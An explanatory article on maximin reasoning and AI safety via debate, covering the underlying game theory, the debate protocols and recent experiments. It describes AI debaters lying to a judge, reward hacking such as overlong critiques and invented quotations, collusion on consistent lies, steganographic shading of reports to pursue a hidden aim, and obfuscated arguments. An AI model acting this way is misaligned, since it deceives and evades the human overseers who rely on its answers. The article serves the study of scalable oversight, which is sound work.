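# AI safety guarantees that assume the AI plays maximin

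## Maximin, and what a guarantee says about an AI

Maximin is a rule for choosing between actions when the results depend on something outside the chooser's control. The chooser works out the worst result each action could have and takes the action whose worst result is best. For example, someone following maximin carries an umbrella when it might rain, because getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella in the sun. John von Neumann put this kind of reasoning at the centre of game theory in 1928, and the statistician Abraham Wald later applied it to decisions under uncertainty in general.

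Researchers have proposed several schemes for keeping powerful AI systems honest or restrained whose proofs use worst-case reasoning. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and a typical result is that an honest debater wins at least a certain fraction of the time, whatever its opponent does. To predict from this that the AI will be honest, we also need an assumption about how the AI chooses, and the one that fits most directly is that it plays maximin. In some schemes, though, the opponent, the human overseer or the designer has to reason about the worst case instead, and the AI can choose however it likes.

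### Players, strategies and payoffs

Game theory studies situations in which the outcome of one agent's action depends on what other agents do. Chess and poker are obvious examples, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* adds elections, wage bargaining and arms races. A description of a game lists the players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to choose. A payoff measures how much the player wants the outcome, so it can represent money, winning an argument, or anything else the player cares about.

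A player may also choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of the player's definite plans, called pure strategies, and its payoff is the average of their payoffs, weighted by those probabilities.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes the others will do. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one more unit by defecting whether the other cooperates or defects, so a player who cares only about these payoffs doesn't need to predict the other's choice.

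Most games have no dominant strategy, so game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one, provided that players can randomize among their strategies. But a game can have several equilibria, so finding them doesn't always settle what the players will do. Suppose that two hunters can each go after a deer or a hare. A hare is worth 1, and a hunter can catch it alone. A deer is worth 2 to each hunter, but catching it takes both of them, and a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Both hunting deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A maximin hunter takes the hare, because the worst case is 1 with the hare and 0 with the deer. A hunter who thinks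 the other is more likely than not to go for the deer does better on average by going for it too.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's equal loss, so the players can't both gain by cooperating, as the hunters can. The same is true of constant-sum games, in which the two payoffs add up to a fixed number. A contest with exactly one winner is constant-sum if each side's payoff is its chance of winning, since the two chances add up to 1.

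### The maximin formula and von Neumann's theorem

Write u(s, t) for the payoff to a player who uses strategy s while the opponent uses strategy t. A maximin player picks the s that achieves

maxₛ minₜ u(s, t).

Reading from the inside out, we first find, for each s, the t that gives the player the lowest payoff. We then choose the s for which that lowest payoff is highest. The result is the player's payoff floor, the highest payoff it can guarantee by its own choice, whatever the others do.

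The main alternative is to maximise expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. A player of this kind has a probability p(t) for each thing the opponent might do, and picks the s that achieves

maxₛ Σₜ p(t) u(s, t).

An average replaces the minimum. The probabilities p(t) are not in the maximin formula, so a maximin player has to know what the opponent could do, but its beliefs about how likely each possibility is don't affect its choice.

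*Failure to Mix* (2025) tested language models on a small betting game that shows what mixing adds. You and an opponent each pick heads or tails at the same time. The table gives your winnings in dollars, and your opponent's are the same with the sign reversed.

| | Opponent picks heads | Opponent picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| You pick heads | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| You pick tails | −1.00 | +1.00 |

If you must pick one side outright, your best floor is −1.00, from picking tails. If your opponent must also pick outright, the lowest cap they can put on your winnings is +1.00. Mixing, or choosing sides at random, can close the gap between the floor and the cap. If you pick heads with probability 2/5, your average winnings are zero whether the opponent picks heads or tails, so your floor rises to 0. An opponent who picks each side with probability 1/2 also caps your average winnings at 0.

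Von Neumann's minimax theorem generalises this. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, if both players can mix,

maxₛ minₜ u(s, t) = minₜ maxₛ u(s, t).

The left side is the most you can secure, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold you. Game theorists call the common number the value of the game. It follows that the equilibria of these games are exactly the pairs of maximin strategies, one for each player, as Nash (1951) observed in *Non-Cooperative Games*, using von Neumann's term "good" strategies. Any maximin strategy of yours forms an equilibrium with any maximin strategy of the opponent's, so the two of you have nothing to coordinate. The hunters did need to coordinate, and maximin and equilibrium play generally differ once players' interests overlap.

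The theorem is about pairs of strategies, so maximin may not be the best reply to a particular opponent. If the opponent in the betting game shows heads 70% of the time, your 2/5 mixture still earns only its guaranteed average of zero, while always picking heads earns an average of 60 cents a round.

### Payoff floors and behaviour predictions

The glossary of *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines the value of a zero-sum game as a number v such that one player "can guarantee" receiving at least v and the other can guarantee losing no more than v. This gives a payoff floor to whoever plays maximin. The floor holds against any opponent, and one can prove it without knowing anything about anybody's psychology, but it doesn't establish that an AI will play maximin. Safety arguments need a prediction of what the AI will do, which is harder to get from the mathematics because it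 requires an assumption about how the AI chooses.

The confusion is older than AI safety. Kadane and Larkey's *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) argues that game theorists searching for "solution concepts" often fail to distinguish normative theory, about how one should play, from positive theory, about how people do play.

In a simple example, an AI debater can argue honestly or lie. If it argues honestly, it wins with probability 2/3 whatever the opponent does. If it lies, its argument contains a flaw, and it wins with probability 1/3 if the opponent finds the flaw and with certainty if the opponent misses it.

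| | Opponent finds the flaw | Opponent misses the flaw | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Lying | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

A maximin debater is honest, because honesty guarantees it a 2/3 chance of winning and lying guarantees at most 1/3. Mixing in some lies lowers the guaranteed chance below 2/3. Any debater can secure a 2/3 chance by being honest, but whether a particular debater will be honest depends on the debater.

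Suppose a debater maximises its expected chance of winning and thinks the opponent will miss the flaw with probability m. Lying then wins with probability m + (1 − m)/3, or 1/3 + 2m/3, which exceeds 2/3 when m exceeds 1/2. So a debater that thinks a miss is more likely than not will lie, even if it accepts the proof that honesty secures a 2/3 chance of winning. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this kind of debater.

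Equilibrium alone does not justify the prediction either. For an opponent that wants to win, finding flaws is a dominant strategy in this table because it helps against a liar and does no harm against an honest debater. Honesty against a flaw-finding opponent is therefore an equilibrium. But whether an opponent finds a flaw often depends on its ability, not its choice. If it cannot find the flaw, the left-hand column is not an option for it. A worst-case argument covers only the opponents that the AI treats as possible, so a debater that *knew* its opponent could not find the flaw would lie even under maximin, since its worst case would be 1 for lying and 2/3 for honesty.

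The guarantee also depends on what the debater takes the worst case over. The figures 2/3 and 1/3 already average over chance, such as the judge's unpredictability. A debater that also assumed the worst about the judge would expect to lose whichever way it argued, so maximin would give it no reason to prefer honesty. The guarantee needs an AI that averages over chance but assumes the worst about its opponent. That combination is coherent, and is a form of what decision theorists call Γ-maximin, in which the chooser considers a set of probability distributions and picks the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. But it is a more specific attitude than caution, and it would be odd to expect an AI to have it by default.

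The example favours lying by assuming that an honest debater does no better against a weak opponent than against a strong one. An honest debater may do better against a weak opponent, and the larger that gain, the more likely the debater must think a miss is before lying improves its chance of winning. If honesty wins with probability 5/6 rather than 2/3 against an opponent that misses flaws, that threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If honesty always wins against such an opponent, it does at least as well as lying against either kind of opponent. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and no belief about the opponent gives lying a better chance of winning. In that case, a guarantee can hold without assuming that the AI plays maximin.

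### The dispute over maximin as a decision rule

If maximin were the rational way to choose, we might hope that a capable enough AI would adopt it. The classic case for the rule is that averaging over possibilities requires weights, and sometimes there are no grounds for choosing any. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) applies the theory of zero-sum two-person games to statistics. A statistician chooses a procedure without knowing the true distribution of the data, and the loss depends on both. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, minimax solutions exist. These are procedures that make the greatest expected loss as small as possible. (Minimax is the same idea as maximin, with losses in place of gains.) The statistician can compute such a solution without assigning probabilities to the distributions.

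The economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin is a poor rule for making decisions. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) reviews John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, in which people choose the principles of their society by maximin, but its objection is to the rule itself. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that you can take only by flying there. Because a plane crash is worse than a poor job, maximin requires you to stay in New York, however unlikely you think a crash and however much you want the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street. Harsanyi thought the basic fault of maximin was that it makes behaviour depend wholly on unlikely misfortunes, however little probability one gives them. He granted that it sometimes leads to sensible decisions,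 but only where maximising expected utility would lead to roughly the same ones.

This seems right about planes and streets, but it has less force against an opponent. An opponent in a zero-sum game gains from your loss and will bring about your worst case if it can, whereas the weather over Lake Michigan does not get worse because you chose Chicago. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued for maximin on the grounds that my adversary wants as much as possible and her gain is my loss, so I should look at the least that each option leaves me. A skilled adversary makes the worst case likely, and then maximin and expected utility recommend the same choice. In the debater example, they do so whenever the opponent finds the flaw more than half the time.

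But the argument depends heavily on "if it can". Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, call it premature to conclude that rational players ought to play maximin even in zero-sum games, even under fairly strong ideas of rationality. They do derive maximin play from three conditions. The player must care only about an action's payoffs and not its label. Strategies that are optimal for both sides in each of two games must stay optimal when a coin toss decides which game they play. And the player must not settle on an action that does worse than some other action against everything the opponent could do. These conditions are mild enough, but the derivation also requires the player to believe that the opponent has the same properties, and an AI may or may not believe this. *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), by the game theorists Robert Aumann and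 Michael Maschler, had already offered examples to cast doubt on minimax play in zero-sum games with several moves.

Harsanyi was hostile to maximin as a general rule, but he defended game theory's solutions where players expect each other to be rational. His *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, a reply to Kadane and Larkey, argues that a player who ignores those solutions throws away important information, namely that the other players are rational and expect everyone else to be rational too. This is a fair reply where players have that information, but an AI debater facing a weaker opponent or a tired human has different information.

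An AI can also depart from maximin without having definite beliefs, because there are other rules for choosing under complete ignorance. The Hurwicz criterion, for example, scores each action by a weighted average of its best and worst results, with the weight on the best result expressing the chooser's optimism. In the debater's table, lying scores highest whenever that weight is above 1/2. So ignorance about the opponent doesn't make the debater honest unless the debater is also pessimistic.

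### Three departures from maximin

A risk-seeking AI may turn down a secure payoff for a gamble that is no better on average, because the gamble offers a chance of a larger prize.

An AI that acts on its beliefs about others will choose whatever has the highest expected payoff against the opponent it expects, as the debater does once it thinks a miss more likely than 1/2. There is some evidence that current language models play this way. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models play newly generated zero-sum card games with betting, over more than 40,000 matches. On 27 games with exactly computed equilibria, frontier models played at the value of the game and weaker models lost to the equilibrium. The models also played against fixed programs, and they won about 0.7 chips more per game when the program's strategy was disclosed to them than when it was hidden.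 A player that kept to its maximin strategy would have played the same way in both conditions, so the frontier models' equilibrium results don't show that capable models converge on maximin. These models used what they learned about their opponent, which fits their instructions to maximise expected chips.

An AI that runs on trained habits may not choose by any such rule. Its policy, the mapping from situations to actions it learned in training, can differ from the strategy it would work out as best. In the heads-or-tails game above, the models in *Failure to Mix* could work out the correct mixture but failed to play it. Honesty in the debater example is a pure strategy, so the debater would not need to randomise, but it could still work out that honesty is best and then play something else.

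## How debate makes honesty the worst-case choice

The example of the honest and the lying debater assumed that honesty secured a 2/3 chance of winning. Debate is an attempt to design a contest in which something like that is true. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't easily check.

### The debate game

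Two AI debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, play as follows.

1. Both see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as picking the debater who said the most useful true thing. Debate is mainly a training method. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, and after training, people can use the model's opening answer without the rest of the debate.

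Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. You might not have thought of either point yourself, but you can judge each one once you hear it. If Alice switches to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument. Unlike in a debating club, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither ever has to defend a falsehood.

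### Minimax search and PSPACE

All the possible debates about a question form a tree. Each branch is a statement, and each path ends in a verdict. To find optimal play, we start from the verdicts and work backwards. On Alice's turns we keep the branch that is best for her, and on Bob's turns we keep the branch that is worst for her. These choices are the max and the min in the maximin formula. The result at the root is Alice's payoff floor.

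No judge could read the whole tree of possible debates. But if both debaters play well, the one path they take is evidence about the paths they avoided, since either debater would have switched to a path that was better for them. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a single move can still watch two professionals play and see who wins.

They make the idea precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI proposes an answer x and H only has to check it, we get the class NP, which includes generalised sudoku, where a filled-in grid is easy to check but may be hard to find. Now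 let Bob reply to x with an objection y. Alice's side wins the question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, if Alice can say something such that the judge sides with Alice whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem in the 2018 paper is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. So a judge with modest powers could, in principle, get correct answers to questions that would take it an astronomically long time to work out.

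One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She must also give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 4 and 2, so two counts that add up to 7 can't both be right. Say Alice claims 4 and 3. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it in the same way, and Bob again picks a half with a wrong count. After four halvings there is one number left, perhaps 15, which Alice has to call prime, and the judge checks that it isn't. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers this takes 100 halvings, but the judge still only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test one number. If Alice gives the true count, Bob has no winning reply.

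In this idealised game, honesty is a dominant strategy, because an honest Alice wins against every possible Bob and no payoff is higher than a certain win. Her honesty therefore does not depend on maximin, although an Alice who was certain that Bob would miss a lie would be indifferent between lying and being honest. But the theorem assumes a judge that never makes mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies.

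### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

With a human judge, an honest debater will sometimes lose, so the proposal depends on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the prime-counting example, the claim is true by construction, because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob can point to it. Whether the claim holds for arguments in ordinary language is an empirical question.

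A small table shows where the argument assumes that the AI plays maximin. Suppose two equally able debaters can each be honest or lie, and an honest debater beats a liar with probability h. If both are honest or both lie, each wins half the time.

| Your chance of winning | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| You are honest | 1/2 | h |
| You lie | 1 − h | 1/2 |

The premise means that h is above 1/2, so honesty is better in both columns and is dominant again. If h is below 1/2, lying is better in both columns, and a maximin debater will lie like any other. Maximin makes a difference when lies lose to a skilled opponent but beat a clumsy one. The table leaves out that case because its debaters are equally skilled.

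The 2018 paper estimated something like h in a toy setting. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. In those debates the liar had to name one wrong digit in advance. When any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar instead, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%. Lying seems to be hard partly because a liar has to keep defending the same false answer.

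Human judges give the honest side a smaller lead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy didn't improve. The debate result gives an h of about 0.58, which is above 1/2 even though these judges mostly began with the wrong answer and the honest debater usually had to change their minds. AI judges weaker than the debaters mostly did not benefit. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

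Rhetoric could cancel out a lead of this size. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or early information that anchored the judge. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. The result suggests that an honest debater who argues plainly could lose to a liar who doesn't. It doesn't show that liars have the advantage, because an honest debater can use jargon too. The effect may be larger than in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge.

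They also told their debaters which tricks to use, so their work doesn't show whether training would teach such tricks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Alice wrote a solution and Bob criticised it. In early runs Bob learned to write at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players. Debate helped once they limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. A model trained without a critic gradually learned to fool the judge, but with a critic the judge stayed about as reliable as before. The accuracy of Alice's answers peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6%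 without one.

### When truth wins in Kovařík and Carey's model

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) formally model debate in two phases. In the answering phase, both debaters know the true state of the world and choose their answers at the same time. In the argumentation phase, they take turns making arguments. Once the answers are fixed, arguing is a zero-sum game in which both players see every move, as in chess, so each pair of answers has a value. Debaters can therefore treat the answering phase as a payoff table like the one above. They say a debate promotes truth if optimal play always leads to a true answer.

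For definite results they turn to a simple case called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and each argument reveals one of them. Debaters can't misreport a feature, because the judge could check it, but they choose which ones to reveal. Each makes N arguments. The judge then updates by Bayes' rule, taking the evidence at face value even though the debaters selected it, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief does better. If the first speaker wants that belief to be high and the second wants it to be low, optimal arguing leads to

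max min … max min f̂,

with one max or min for each feature revealed, where f̂ is the judge's final belief. Swapping the two debaters' aims gives a second number, and the optimal answers are those between the two.

The optimal answers in a debate need not be true. If the truth depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so honesty guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, and the true answer wins. If it depends on N + 1 features, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

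The simplest example is a question whose answer is yes only if several features all have the right value. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound, and the judge initially thinks each bolt is as likely to be sound as not. All ten are in fact sound, but each debater can make only five arguments. One debater shows the judge five sound bolts, while the other makes irrelevant points about the colour of the railings. The judge now thinks the bridge is safe with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so a debater who answers "about 3%" will beat one who truthfully calls the bridge safe. With ten arguments each, the truthful debater could have shown the judge every bolt and won.

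Making the AI more cautious wouldn't fix this failure. If both sides argue optimally afterwards, 3% is the best answer whatever the opponent answers, so a maximin debater gives it too.

Debate also goes wrong when the question is whether the number of sound bolts is even, because the judge stays at 50% until someone reveals the last bolt. A losing debater can also stall by raising doubts that each take the opponent a turn to answer. Debate works better when the evidence consists of independent pros and cons. These add up, so the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge's belief can still be off, though, if one side has more good evidence than it has turns.

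Kovařík and Carey draw a practical test from this. If a debate's result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order, the result probably isn't a reliable guide to the truth. The detective-story debates do badly on this test. Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap, but the gap is much larger than the effect of the rhetorical tricks.

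### Why the rewards must be opposed

Human discussions often go better when the participants share the credit, so we might want to reward both debaters for a good debate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both when both are honest. But the designers can't test for honesty independently, and if they could, they wouldn't need the debate. Two debaters could agree on lies that sound consistent and both collect the reward. Covering for each other can then become an equilibrium alongside honesty, much as hunting hare was an equilibrium alongside hunting deer.

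*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (Kovařík, 2020) shows that penalising both debaters can do similar damage. Suppose Alice notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in Bob's proposal. Alice has a 50% chance of winning without mentioning the flaw. Mentioning it has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, but if the judge isn't confused, Alice's chance of winning rises to 55%. Whether Alice should mention the flaw depends on what happens when the judge is confused.

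| If the judge is confused | Alice stays silent | Alice points out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw, worth half a win | 50% | 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 50% = 54.5% |
| Both debaters lose | 50% | 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% |

Alice speaks up under the first rule but stays silent under the second, so the judge never hears about the flaw. More generally, let g be the gain from a criticism when the judge follows it, and c the chance of confusion. Under the draw rule, speaking raises Alice's expected payoff by (1 − c)g, which is positive whenever g is. If both lose, speaking raises it only when g is greater than c/(2(1 − c)), which is about 5.6 points here. This threshold rises with c, so the both-lose rule most discourages criticisms that are hard to explain, which are probably the ones where the judge most needs help.

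In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's reward was the fraction r of the judge's votes that went to Alice, and Bob's was 1 − r. One version of Bob's prompt asked for an "honest broker" who would confirm correct solutions. After training, this Bob behaved just like one prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. It rarely conceded, and it quibbled over the wording of problems. So opposed rewards reliably produce a critic, but not necessarily an honest one. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them.

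Opposed rewards also don't help if the judge can't check anything. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a zero-sum debate in which debaters can send any message without penalty, and proves that the judge can do no better than ignore the debate. Prime counting avoids this problem because it ends with a number the judge can test.

### From an honest equilibrium to an honest AI

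Irving and colleagues hope that, if the premise holds and the rewards are opposed, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly defines success as every equilibrium giving correct answers to almost all questions. Concluding from this that the AI will be honest requires two more assumptions.

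One assumption is that the AI cares only about the verdict. Kovařík treats the possibility that it cares about something else as a separate problem, which any advanced AI would raise with or without debate. An AI with a goal it values more than winning might lose on purpose. It might also pursue a second goal without reducing its chance of winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a debater the payoff Φ + λΨ, where Φ is success in the debate, Ψ is a hidden aim, and λ is the weight on that aim. In the paper's debate, Alice reports a series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors, so she can shade the reports slightly to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though every verdict is correct. Maximin doesn't prevent this, because when many strategies have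 the same worst-case chance of winning, a hidden aim can determine which one the AI plays.

The other assumption is that the AI plays the equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the equilibrium strategies are the maximin strategies, so two debaters that each maximise their expected chance of winning and have fully adapted to each other are both playing maximin, whether or not either thinks about the worst case. Ordinary training on wins and losses could in principle produce such debaters, but whether it will is a harder question.

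OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short introduction to the proposal, concedes that neither optimal play nor correct statements are guaranteed. Play that is merely close to optimal might not be close to honest, and debaters that have become honest might forget how to refute lies. Kenton and colleagues found some encouraging evidence. When they matched each debater against earlier and later versions of its opponent, win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles. When they prompted Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the prompt, and Alice's accuracy peaked at about the usual level. But they acknowledge that a prompt is a mild test, and a model with its own reasons for hiding something could avoid trying the arguments that training would reward.

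In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) wrote that a developer would have to show that training came close to an equilibrium, that the model did not hold back strategies that would have earned it much more reward, and that the human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind.

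How much we must assume about the opponent depends on the protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes one in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters.

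## What kind of equilibrium each debate protocol needs

In the prime-counting game, Bob could expose a false total because he knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. He always knows this if he has unlimited computing power, as the 2018 theorem assumes. A real debater might know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is, and a liar can exploit that.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

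*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't reliably tell which, since that would let him work out the factors. So he has to guess, and Alice splits whichever range he picks in the same way. By the end, the range he is left with almost certainly contains no factors.

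Bob can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere in Alice's argument. But Alice can say the same about Bob's proof that the quick test works. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will almost always find those steps correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because Bob might be able to explain that a mistake in his own proof would be much easier to find. They saw no similar defense in debates on their physics questions. In those debates, a liar can start from the answer and pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The liar argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest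 arguments could look just as long and fragile. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

Suppose an argument splits into 10 sub-claims, each of those into 10 more, and so on for six levels, ending in a million small claims. If only one is false and Bob guesses at every level, he finds it one time in a million. Making Alice more cautious wouldn't help, since even if she plays maximin, she has little to fear from an opponent she knows can only guess.

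### One reply for every liar, or one for each

Researchers have responded by changing the rules of debate. To compare the guarantees of the resulting protocols, let A be Alice's strategy and B be Bob's. As before, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". Suppose Alice is lying.

- ∃B ∀A means that Bob has a single strategy that beats every lying Alice.
- ∀A ∃B means only that each lying Alice has some Bob who beats her, and it may be a different Bob each time.

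The order matters in the heads-or-tails game too. Your opponent has a winning reply to either side you show, but no single choice wins against both. The weaker guarantee, ∀A ∃B, is called a Stackelberg condition, after Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before replying.

The original debate game had the stronger kind of guarantee. Its alternating "there is" and "for every" quantifiers are equivalent to ∃A ∀B, because a strategy can make each statement depend on the replies so far. But Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists.

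### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debaters need only a moderate amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

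People don't always agree about a step, so Alice also has to predict their judgments. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She estimates that a human rater would agree about the flaw with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

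The guarantee has two halves:

- If the claim is true, ∃A ∀B: the judge accepts it with probability at least c.
- If the claim is false, ∃B ∀A: the judge accepts it with probability at most s.

Here c is above 1/2 and s is below it. Computer scientists call the half about true claims "completeness" and the half about false claims "soundness". In both halves, the debater who is right has a single strategy that works against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power.

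Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this with c = 1 and s = 0 for the case where people always give the same answer to the same question. A debater who is right can then be sure of winning by being honest, so honesty is a dominant strategy for that debater.

If people's answers vary, the proof gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. This guarantees only a minimum payoff, so the same problem arises as in the example of the honest and the lying debater. If a lie always beats a careless Bob but the truth still wins only 3/5 of the time, Alice is more likely to win by lying once she thinks Bob is careless with probability above 1/3.

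Repeating the debate makes this problem less serious. If Alice and Bob hold 101 debates and the majority decides, the truth wins at least 98% of the time, and a lie wins at most about 2% of the time against an honest Bob. Alice then gains from lying only if she is about 98% sure that Bob is careless. So if the designers run more debates, they can drop most of the assumption that Alice plays maximin.

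The number of human judgments per debate doesn't grow with the length of the argument, as long as small shifts in individual judgments don't add up to a large shift in the conclusion. The main limitation is that Alice has to be able to write down the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

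### Prover-estimator debate

Recursive debates, such as the prime-counting debate, let the debaters focus on one part of an argument when the whole is too long to write out. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also allows this but no longer requires Bob to find the mistake.

1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
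3. Alice picks a sub-claim to debate next, and later states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

The debate ends with a claim small enough for a person to judge. The game is zero-sum, and Alice scores when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors. In the last round, his errors are measured against the person's judgment. In earlier rounds, they are measured against his own later estimates, because his probability for a claim should match what his probabilities for its parts imply.

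Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a mistake the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't locate.

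An honest Alice can still beat a dishonest Bob. If Bob starts with a badly wrong probability, he must either stay wrong until the human judgment or switch to the truth and contradict himself. The stakes rise each round, so what Alice wins at that point outweighs all her earlier losses.

Let V be Alice's payoff, d the number of levels in the argument, and ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is. The guarantee is roughly:

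- ∃A ∀B: on almost every question, the expected value of V is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.
- ∀A ∃B: averaged over questions, V is at most Pr(A answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The first line applies to an honest Alice with a good enough argument. In the second, an Alice who is always wrong earns at most η, an error that Bob can make as small as he likes by using more computation. The difference in payoff between honesty and lying can be small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256 on a scale from −1 to 1.

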